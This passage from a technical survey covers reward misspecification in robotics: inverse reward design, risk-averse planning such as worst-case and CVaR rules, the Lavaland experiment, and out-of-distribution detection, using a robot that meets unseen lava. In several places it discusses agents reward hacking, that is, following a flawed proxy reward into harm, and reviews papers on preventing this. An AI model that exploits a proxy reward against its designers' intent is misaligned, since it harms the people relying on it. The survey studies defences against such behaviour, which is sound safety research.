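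*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that last requirement by giving the robot a set of models the user might have. For example, a tourist who asks for a route to a museum may expect to pass certain landmarks but not mention them because she doesn't know about the metro. The robot finds the states that are unavoidable in each possible model and treats them as possible unstated goals. It then plans its questions to ask as few as possible. On 4-by-4 grids it asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about everything. Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

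With lava, unlike with the switches, Alice was right about how her training maps worked, so Rob's inference from them is sound. Expectation alignment may do worse here. If Alice believes that the cells on the direct line are dirt, every optimal policy in her model crosses them, and the algorithm concludes that those cells cannot be forbidden and may be goals. It does better if the states record terrain as well as position. A lava cell is then a state that none of her optimal policies visits, so the robot avoids it or asks.

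### Options the designer never considered

The normalising constant sums over the proxies that Alice could have written, and Rob has to guess what they were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when such a guess is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she did not notice the cheaper one next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

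The experiments covered five kinds of error on four grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her own set of options, and the robot inferred her reward as if she had chosen from a different set. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with inferring from the correct set, so a negative value means the error helped.

| Robot's assumed set compared with the real one | Best option available to | Mean regret |
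|---|---|---|
| Smaller | both | 0.04 |
| Larger | both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | both | −0.001 |
| Larger | robot's assumed set only | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | robot's assumed set only | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had only poor routes to choose from and picked the one with less lava. Every alternative the robot imagined was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that she wanted long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a set that is too large rather than too small, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely.

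The experiments used demonstrations, but the paper lists proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with the same weakness, and a closed-set classifier could easily cause it. Suppose one of Alice's training maps did have a patch of lava on the direct line, and nobody noticed. Her classifier labels the lava as dirt, and every reward she considers writing on the three categories sends Rob across it. Rob will conclude that she chose not to penalise lava if it assumes that she could have put a weight on channel four, but it will conclude nothing from her choice if it knows that all her options led across.

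When training really contained no lava, this kind of error does not affect k. Every option produces a channel-four total of zero, so k drops out of the constant whatever set of options Rob assumes. The same holds for any β and for systematic errors, as long as Alice's mistakes do not depend on how she feels about lava. The doubtful premises about designers therefore mostly affect the weights of known categories. For lava, Rob needs a correct record of what training contained, features that distinguish lava from the known terrains, and a prior wide enough to include a heavy penalty. The prior could also lean towards a penalty, since danger is one reason a category is missing from training.

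## Planning when the reward of a category is uncertain

Inverse reward design leaves Rob with many candidate rewards for lava, but Rob still has to pick one route. The obvious rule is to pick the route with the highest average reward over the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rule throws the uncertainty away. The reward is linear in the weights, so

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ),

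and the planner does exactly what it would do if it were certain of the average weights.

Suppose k, the unknown weight on channel four, is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. The reward for a cell of lava is then −1.39, 0.61 or 2.61, with a mean of 0.61. Dirt is worth 0.1, so a planner that uses the mean enters the lava. It would do the same if the three values of k were −1,000, 0 and 1,000. A planner that scores each terrain by its lowest possible reward compares −1.39 with 0.1 and stays on the dirt. It would cross six cells of grass, worth −1.2 in total, to avoid one cell of lava.

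*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a reward inferred from a demonstration. The agent knew the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, and the demonstration was consistent with either crossing that tile or going round it. With the average reward, crossing was worth 8.0 and going round 5.2, so the agent crossed. When it planned with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

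### One worst case per route or one per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They tried two versions of this rule. The first finds the worst weights for the whole route:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ).

The second finds the worst weights separately at each time step and adds up the results:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ),

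where φ(sₜ) is the feature vector of the state at step t.

The per-route and per-step rules differ when the samples penalise different categories. Suppose Rob meets lava and ice, both absent from training, and has drawn two samples. In one, lava is worth −1.39 and ice 2.61, and in the other the values are swapped. A route over one cell of each earns 1.22 under both samples, so the per-route rule ranks it above a route over two cells of dirt, worth 0.2. The per-step rule values the lava and ice route at −2.78 because it uses the lower value for each terrain, although neither sample contains both low values.

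The per-step rule is therefore more conservative, and it can be too pessimistic if Rob has good reason to think that only one of the two terrains is harmful. But it worked much better in preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the choice between the two rules affected the results more than any other choice. They suspect this is because the number of samples was small. The per-step rule works if one sample penalises lava and another penalises ice, whereas the per-route rule needs a single sample that penalises both.

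The gap grows quickly with the number of unfamiliar terrains. Suppose there are four, and Rob draws ten samples, each with an independent one-in-three chance of penalising each terrain. The chance that every terrain is penalised in at least one sample is (1 − (2/3)¹⁰)⁴, or 93 per cent. The chance that at least one sample penalises all four is 1 − (1 − (1/3)⁴)¹⁰, or 12 per cent.

The per-step rule is also easier to compute because it gives each cell a fixed value that an ordinary planner can use, whereas the per-route rule needs a special method such as linear programming. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related construction that applies a risk measure at every step to a posterior over the environment's parameters.

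### Why caution needs a reference point

Adding the same feature vector to every option can affect a worst-case planner, a weakness that a planner using the mean does not have. The shift leaves the posterior unchanged, as the previous section explained, but it adds a different amount under each candidate reward, so it can change which candidate is the worst.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. If the designer happens to encode the features so that the second action's are all zero, its reward is zero under every candidate. The planner then picks the first action only if its reward is above zero under every candidate. Encoding the first action as zeros would give it the same advantage.

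Rob's choice between one cell of lava and one cell of dirt shows how much can depend on this. Every row of the table uses the same beliefs about k.

| Reference point | Worst case for lava | Worst case for dirt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards as computed) | −1.39 | 0.1 | Dirt |
| Dirt counts as zero | −1.49 | 0 | Dirt |
| Lava counts as zero | 0 | −2.51 | Lava |
| Log of the normalising constant | −1.69 | −2.59 | Lava |

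The original calculation gave a good result because dirt has the same reward for every value of k. In real posteriors, the reward of familiar terrain is also uncertain, so a planner needs a deliberately chosen reference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. One sets the reward of the initial state to zero under every candidate, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when the posterior gives little guidance. Another uses the average feature counts that the proxy produces in training, and the robot then falls back on behaviour that resembles its training. The last subtracts from each candidate wᵢ the constant

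cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ,

which turns a route's reward into the log of its probability under the maximum-entropy model. A route scores well if it compares well with the other available routes under every candidate.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let Rob find a route like those from training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. A new site with neither grass nor dirt, for example, would have no such route.

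The log constant leads Rob into the lava in the table because it counts a missed gain as a loss. If k is 2, staying on the dirt means giving up 2.51. Minimax regret, the criterion in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), has a similar effect. The planner minimises its largest possible regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy for the real environment. Rob's largest regret is 2.51 on dirt and 1.49 on lava, so he enters the lava. If k could also be −10, the largest regret for lava would be 9.49 and Rob would stay out. Such rules protect Rob only if his candidates include harms larger than the gains he might miss.

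### Averaging over the worst cases

Planning for the single worst sample makes Rob's behaviour depend on one draw from the posterior. If the posterior has no lower limit, the worst sample also tends to get worse as Rob draws more of them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a milder rule that averages the outcomes over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. Value at risk, an older measure, is the threshold at which those cases begin, and does not measure how bad they are. If 4 per cent of Rob's candidates gave lava a reward of −1,000, the 5 per cent threshold could be harmless, but the CVaR would be below −700 as long as the other candidates were moderate.

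Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built an algorithm, BROIL, on this measure. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where performance varies with the candidate reward. With λ = 1 the planner uses only the mean, and with λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. BROIL accepts any posterior over rewards, including one from inverse reward design, and finds the policy by linear programming. If Rob takes the CVaR over the worst third of his three candidates, a cell of lava scores 0.61λ − 1.39(1 − λ), or 2λ − 1.39. He prefers it to dirt only if λ is above about 0.75.

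In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacement was expensive, while leaving a machine alone was cheap on average but had a long tail of possible costs that grew with the machine's age. The policy based on the mean never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two middle stages of ageing. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the worst 1 per cent of cases.

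A second test, on a grid of white and red cells, compared policies with and without a reference point. The demonstrator kept to white cells but never visited one corner, from which the shortest way out crossed red. When Brown and colleagues measured performance as total reward, even the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red cell, because some candidate rewards penalized white cells too, and red ones only slightly more, which made a long detour over white risky as well. When they measured performance relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that, with the relative measure, the agent copies the demonstrator where it is uncertain but can still do better where the posterior gives high confidence that a state is good or bad.

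The benefit of this caution depends on the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies on 100 random grids, scoring them on a scale from 0 (a random policy) to 100 (the best policy). The CVaR policies maximised the average over the worst 10 per cent of rewards.

| Source of the posterior | True reward, mean policy | True reward, CVaR policy | Worst 10 per cent, mean policy | Worst 10 per cent, CVaR policy |
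|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling method, used as the standard | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Their faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| Earlier approximation, overconfident | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With the best posterior, planning cautiously did not reduce the true reward and slightly improved results in the bad cases. With the faster approximation, it reduced the true reward by about four points, and the gain in the bad cases was too small to distinguish from chance. Caution helped most where the posterior was worst, although the resulting policies still scored far below the others. The policy that was best for the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst 10 per cent of cases because it passed through states that the demonstrations had not covered, so a cautious planner would judge it risky.

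### A robot that had never seen mud

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, using a simulated ground robot in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. From these demonstrations, their method, RABRL, computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, each of which gave every terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1.

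Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan with many rewards at once, but RABRL fixes a single weight for each terrain before deployment. It measures uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when the weight is certain and 1 when all values are equally likely. If the entropy reaches a threshold, RABRL uses the lowest weight, −2; otherwise it uses the average. The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one set of weights. The robot made five runs in each of three test scenarios. The table gives the average share of the route in mud, followed by the average path length.

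| Reward model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RABRL, uniform prior | 21%, 336 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 455 |
| RABRL, informed prior | 6%, 343 | 0%, 431 | 0%, 493 |
| Maximum entropy | 31%, 327 | 17%, 267 | 90%, 465 |

The maximum-entropy model gave mud a weight of zero, the value it started with, because nothing in the demonstrations could change it. Grass received −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. RABRL kept the robot out of the mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In the second scenario, this made the route over 60 per cent longer.

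However, the worst-case part of RABRL did not affect these results, because the entropy for mud was below the threshold of 0.99 that Ellis and colleagues set. It was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the robot planned with average weights for mud of −0.69 and −1.25, respectively. A threshold of 0.95 would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2 under the uniform prior, leaving no difference in weight to steer the robot toward grass.

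The averages were enough because of the prior. The demonstrations left almost no doubt that asphalt had a weight of 1, the highest allowed, so a terrain with no evidence about its weight had to have a lower average. Four equally likely values from −2 to 1 average −0.5. The uniform prior also excluded reward functions with the same weight on all three terrains, which removed some of the candidates that gave mud a high weight and lowered its average further.

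The robot also had an advantage over Rob because the simulator supplied perfect terrain labels, including one for mud. Only the weight for mud was missing. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a feature, and Alice's closed-set classifier would not provide one.

### Caution built into the prior

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the same effect on purpose in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent maximises expected reward, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, while actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from then on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent lowers this bound to −1, and at this level the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

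For Rob, this would mean widening the range of k only on the negative side. If k is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 2, the average reward for lava is −5.39, and even the planner that uses the mean stays on the dirt.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it. No computer can run this idealised agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation.

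*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses no prior. Its method maximises the worst case over every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The correlation does not limit the reward elsewhere, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. If the reference policy is Rob's behaviour in training, and the states record the terrain, the method rules out lava and every other new terrain.

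### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot, Rob, would avoid a giant pot of gold as it avoids lava. A worst-case planner considers only the lowest candidate reward, which may be the same for both objects before anyone has told Rob about either. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the same limitation. Their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and it may be unable to achieve results that require more skill than any mentor has.

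A cautious robot may also give up on its task. Suppose a strip of unfamiliar gravel, one cell wide, separates Rob from the target, and he has the same beliefs about gravel as about lava. Reaching the target is worth 1, so crossing has a worst case of 1 − 1.39 = −0.39. If stopping is worth 0, Rob stops short of the target. The method of Liu, Sun and Zheng could not help him choose between several such routes, since each would have an unlimited worst case.

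BROIL's mixed objective does better here. With the CVaR again taken over the worst third, crossing the gravel scores 2λ − 0.39, so Rob will cross if λ is above about 0.2. If λ is also below about 0.75, he crosses only when there is no dirt path, but he would then cross even if the strip were lava.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes another soft rule, which gives rewards less weight where value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method assumes that errors in the reward grow with this disagreement, but models trained on the same three terrains may all make the same mistake about lava.

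Brown and colleagues suggest matching caution to the stakes. A car that detects an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could kill someone. A vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar floor pattern can reasonably carry on. They also warn that a car that plans only to avoid rare disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway.

How cautious a robot should be depends as much on its alternatives as on the stakes. A robot gives up little by being cautious when a familiar route of similar length exists, as it did for the simulated robot in two of the three scenarios, or when stopping is safe, which is usually true for Rob on a garden path but not for a car in fast traffic. It gives up a lot when unfamiliar things are common and mostly harmless, because a robot that always goes round them never finds out which ones it could have crossed.

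## The Lavaland experiment: raw observations against classifier features

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design and worst-case planning together in Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice's problem. The robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid with four kinds of terrain: grass, dirt, target and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The proxy reward comes from training maps without lava, but the test maps contain lava.

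A random generator produced the maps. It made neighbouring cells more likely to match, so terrain tends to form patches, and it kept each map close to a chosen mix of terrain. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The ratio of dirt to grass is the same in both, so Lavaland tests the effect of a new category with little interference from other kinds of distribution shift.

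The experiment compared three agents by the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The literal agent maximised the proxy as written. The other two used IRD, each with a different approximation of the normalising constant, and planned for the worst of the reward functions they had sampled.

### An indicator for every category

The first two conditions gave the robot direct information about terrain. In the side-effects condition, each cell had four indicators, one per terrain. The lava indicator was zero throughout training, so training did not constrain its weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because a designer who has forgotten about lava will not build an indicator for it.

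The reward-hacking condition used two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target but not lava. The sensors always agreed in training, but on lava one reported target and the other grass. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) specifies that the proxy used only the sensor that mistook lava for target. The 2017 paper describes the sensors the other way round, but then a literal agent would have read lava as grass and had no reason to approach it.

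Alice's rewards of +1, +0.1 and −0.2 show how IRD helps here. Suppose a share a of the weight is on the first sensor and the rest is on the second. Every value of a gives the same rewards in training because the sensors agree. For lava, the reward is

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−0.2) = 1.2a − 0.2.

The proxy has a = 1 and gives lava a reward of +1. A candidate with a = 0 gives lava −0.2, so a planner that considers both will prefer dirt to lava. The real target is worth +1 under every candidate, so the robot still goes there.

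The method works because the robot can detect when two features no longer match. Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, calls the results encouraging but warns that such mismatches might be much harder to notice in a complex environment. Lavaland had only three pairs of indicators to compare.

The researchers drew the proxies for these two conditions at random, so the runs do not test whether real designers write rewards that work well in training. This matters little for the lava indicator, because its weight would remain undetermined no matter who wrote the proxy.

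### Lava hidden in the readings

The other two conditions replaced the indicators with readings of 50 numbers. The terrain of a cell s determined the average reading μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary around that average. The simulator then drew the cell's reading from a Gaussian (normal) distribution:

φ(s) ~ N(μ, Σ).

Lava had its own average and covariance. The robot received the readings but not the terrain that produced them.

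The researchers built the raw-observation proxy by running their linear regression on 1,000 sampled readings of grass, dirt and target, which gave one weight for each of the 50 numbers. They built the classifier-based proxy by making a classifier with the same three categories and using the rewards as weights on its output. The reviews of the original submission by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote an earlier reason for the regression, which was that most random reward functions are "uninteresting" when there are many features.

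| Condition | What the robot receives | Proxy reward | How lava appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Four terrain indicators | Random weights | Its own indicator switches on |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Random weights on one sensor | Target to one sensor, grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers | Linear regression on the readings | An unfamiliar reading |
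| Classifier features | 50 numbers, which a classifier sorts | +1, +0.1 or −0.2 according to the label | Grass, dirt or target |

In the classifier condition, the IRD agents apparently still looked for a true reward that was linear in the 50 numbers, even though the proxy used only the labels. So they could, in principle, be uncertain about lava.

### Results

IRD reduced contact with lava in both indicator conditions. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, and the IRD agents largely avoided lava without an indicator for it. All three agents did worse with classifier features, a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "much more difficult across all methods".

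A bar chart shows the results, and the text gives no percentages. The chart's scale runs to 0.4 for the indicator conditions and to 0.8 for the other two, so bars of equal height represent twice as many failures in the second pair.

A robot that is indifferent to lava will still sometimes enter it by chance. If each cell on a route independently has a 5 per cent chance of being lava, such a robot will hit lava on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, of ten-cell routes and on 64 per cent of twenty-cell routes. The true rates would be lower because lava forms patches, and a route that misses one lava cell will often miss its neighbours too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not report the grid size or route lengths, so it is hard to tell how many of the literal agent's failures came from attraction to lava and how many from indifference.

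A reviewer asked what the chart's error bars meant. The published paper does not explain them or give the number of runs, so small differences between the two IRD approximations deserve little weight.

The results for the indicator conditions may also somewhat overstate IRD's performance, because the researchers chose their planning method in a preliminary comparison that used the feature encodings from those same two conditions. The hidden-category conditions are the fairer test because the researchers did not tune the planning method on them.

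### Two explanations for the classifier result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the literal agent's poor results to the false targets described earlier, since a single mislabelled lava cell can attract the robot.

A rough calculation suggests why regression causes this less often. The paper doesn't report how the average readings were placed, so the calculation assumes that all four have the same length and point in random directions. In 50 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the lava reading has little in common with the other three. If the noise is small, the smallest-norm regression then gives lava an average reward of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Lava is worth more than dirt about a quarter of the time, but its reward almost never comes close to the target's +1. The classifier must give lava one of its three labels, and by symmetry that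 label is "target" a third of the time. Under these assumptions, the literal agent is roughly indifferent to lava with regression but often attracted to it with the classifier.

The four-channel example gave a much higher reward of 0.61 because its lava reading overlapped heavily with the target's. Regression's advantage therefore depends on how closely the new category resembles the most valuable known one.

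The explanation for IRD is different. An IRD agent infers the true reward from training behaviour, and in the classifier condition that behaviour comes from a robot that plans on labels, which are a nonlinear function of the readings. The agent has to find linear weights that account for this behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights are. Finding the weights is much easier when the proxy came from a regression, because the proxy is then a linear function of the readings.

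In the four-channel example, the classifier-based reward gives every correctly labelled dirt cell a value of exactly 0.1. The closest linear reward has weights of (1, 0.1, −0.2, 0). With noise of 0.1 in each channel, its value for dirt varies from cell to cell with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A designer with those weights would want Rob to seek out the dirt cells with the best readings. Rob ignores these differences when planning on labels, so even the best linear candidate does not fully explain the behaviour.

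Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either one separately. The researchers could have tested their account of why inference was harder by letting the IRD agent consider nonlinear rewards. If the agent had then avoided lava as well as it did with raw observations, the result would have supported that account.

### What the lava count leaves out

The Lavaland experiment measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used two measures, which were more informative together: how often the agent reached the goal and how often it entered the lava. Its environments were 5-by-5 grids with one goal and one lava cell. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, but entering lava did not. An agent that stood still would have avoided the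 lava but never reached the goal.

In the two examples that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the IRD robot took a route round the lava in one and went to the real target in the other, rather than freezing. The planning method that did best in their preliminary comparison also encouraged behaviour similar to that in training, which would normally include going to the target. But they do not report how often the robot reached the target or how much longer its routes were.

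Avoiding unfamiliar terrain also had little downside on the test maps. The only new terrain was lava, which was harmful and covered only a twentieth of the map, so the robot could usually go around it. A robot that avoided everything unfamiliar could do as well as one that had learned something about what the designer wanted. Adding a harmless new terrain, such as gravel, would have shown how much useful ground the IRD robot avoided.

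The experiment also does not separate the effect of inference from that of cautious planning, because the literal agent used neither and both IRD agents used both. Testing a robot that planned with the average of the posterior would have isolated the effect of inference. It would also have been useful to test a robot that avoided readings unlike those in training without inferring a reward. If that robot had matched the IRD agents, inference would have added little to their avoidance of lava.

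The Gaussian readings also favoured the raw-observation condition. With only four average readings in 50 dimensions, some set of linear weights can almost always give the four terrains any chosen average rewards, including a heavy penalty for lava. The IRD agent's linear candidates could therefore include a good approximation of the true reward. This is not guaranteed with three colour channels and four terrains. Photographs of a terrain also vary with light, distance and viewpoint, and a single Gaussian describes this variation poorly. A reward fitted to camera pixels might do much worse than the one in Lavaland, just as Shen and colleagues' rewards fitted to raw text lost most of their accuracy in unfamiliar environments.

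### What the closed list contributed

The first condition of the experiment is evidence that named categories are not the main problem. Its four indicators amount to a perfect classifier with a category for lava, and IRD did well with them even though training had given no information about the reward for lava. The classifier condition, by contrast, had no category for lava and made the IRD agents reason about labels in terms of raw readings.

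If the classifier could also output "none of these", that label would hardly ever appear on the training maps, so training would provide almost no evidence about its reward weight. An IRD agent that included this weight in its candidate reward functions would be in nearly the same position as in the side-effects condition, and a cautious planner would avoid cells with the new label. The literal agent would still depend on whatever reward Alice had chosen for that label.

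The benefit of the extra label would depend on the share of lava cells the classifier assigned to it. In the earlier example with five lava cells and random labels, the chance of at least one false target was 87 per cent. If the classifier gave 90 per cent of lava cells the extra label and spread the rest evenly over the three old labels, the chance would fall to about 16 per cent, or roughly one map in six.

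The mismatch between labels and linear rewards arises with any classifier that picks a single label, whether or not it has an extra category. An IRD agent can avoid this mismatch by putting its candidate weights on the labels themselves. With a closed list of labels, however, doing so removes its uncertainty about lava, so the agent cannot both explain the proxy well and remain uncertain about what the proxy leaves out. With a reliable "none of these" label, it could do both. Much of IRD's difficulty with classifier features may therefore come from the closed list, but the Lavaland experiment did not test this by including a classifier with such a label.

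### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between raw observations and classifier features. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) reuses the planning method, either taking the worst sampled reward for each state or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. It mainly changes the queries put to the designer, extending them to several environments at once.

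The earlier experiments by Ellis and colleagues and by Bajgar and colleagues are closer to Lavaland's side-effects condition than to its hidden-category ones, because the agent could already tell the unfamiliar terrain or tile apart from the rest. Ellis and colleagues point out that errors in perception and mapping would affect the robot's decisions if it ran fully online.

One reviewer of the Lavaland paper wanted to see the method tested on a real-world task with a human-supplied reward. Ratner and colleagues later had people write the rewards, but for known features on simulated tasks. A fuller test would have people define rewards both on camera readings and on a classifier's labels, then send the robot over ground that neither those people nor the classifier had seen.

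## Recognising and naming unknown categories at deployment

Alice can keep her table of rewards and still relax the closed list of categories it relies on. A detector can reject readings that fit none of her categories, a vision model can look for any category she types in, and a language model can match a new thing to a known one by its purpose. With all three, Rob still needs a default reward for whatever remains unmatched, and a bad default can undo the benefit of recognising that something is unknown.

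### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines open-set recognition as training a model on K of N categories and then giving it inputs from all N. The model must label inputs from the K familiar categories correctly and flag the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for a classifier is much the same task, though the term covers a wider range of methods. Most methods compute a score for each input and reject inputs whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

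The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability. Another common one is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its output, μ_c is their average for category c, and Σ is their covariance. Because of Σ, a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.

Both scores are easy to compute in the four-channel example, using the channels as features with noise of 0.1 in each. The table uses average readings, so its distances leave out the noise, which would add about 4 to each distance, or 3 without channel four.

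| Reading | Highest probability | Distance | Distance without channel four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Half dirt, half grass | 0.42 | 50 | 50 |
| Lava | 0.52 | 126 | 26 |
| Lava at ten times the strength | 0.997 | 13,500 | 3,500 |

To accept 95 per cent of ordinary terrain, Alice would set the limit at about 0.72 for the probability or 9.5 for the distance. Either limit catches lava at its ordinary strength. But the probability check accepts the stronger lava, as explained earlier, and ranks a harmless mixture of dirt and grass as more unusual than lava. The distance check also rejects the mixture, but it ranks lava as more unusual, so Alice could raise the limit to accept the mixture and still reject lava. Without channel four, the distance check ranks the mixture as more unusual than lava.

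A network may well discard something like channel four, since it only has to learn what separates the known categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

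A second measure, FPR@95, matters more for Alice. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. For Rob, it would be the share of lava he treats as ordinary ground. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Detectors that used scores based on the classifier's output accepted over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average.

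### What the detectors miss

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve this, because the detectors do not measure what engineers need to know, which is whether an input comes from a new category. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a probability score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them, and its uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

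The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error came from the features themselves. No real detector has this advantage. Even with the largest vision model they tested, the classifier fell more than 5 per cent short of a perfect score on the hardest set. They also limited the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set could make detection worse on others. Alice would therefore need examples of lava to know which directions to keep.

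The same problem affects an explicit "unknown" class. In one test, the known categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples for the "unknown" class were cups and skyscrapers. The class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of unfamiliar examples. In tests, it improved detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent when familiar categories changed in appearance. Rob might then detect lava more often but recognise grass at night less often. A different method measures uncertainty about the network's weights, but that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, and in one experiment detection got worse with more data. The earlier regression became overconfident about channel four in the same way.

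A more accurate model of how probable each reading is in training can be worse at detecting unfamiliar readings, as Li and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose familiar readings follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar readings assigns −2 and +2 the same probability, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower probability to larger readings and reaches 0.92, the best possible. Which model detects better depends on where the unfamiliar readings lie, and the training data contain no information about that.

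An observation's unfamiliarity is also not a reliable sign that its reward is wrong. Grass at night may look unfamiliar, but its reward is still correct if the classifier labels it as grass. Lava that closely resembles dirt gets a badly wrong reward even though it looks familiar. A detector that perfectly identified new conditions would stop Rob on many lawns where he could safely continue, so Alice needs one that responds to new categories and ignores changes in light.

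### Limits on learning a detector

Some of these failures are unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm that sees only familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much data it gets. Under some conditions, this is true even if the two never overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. But they find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

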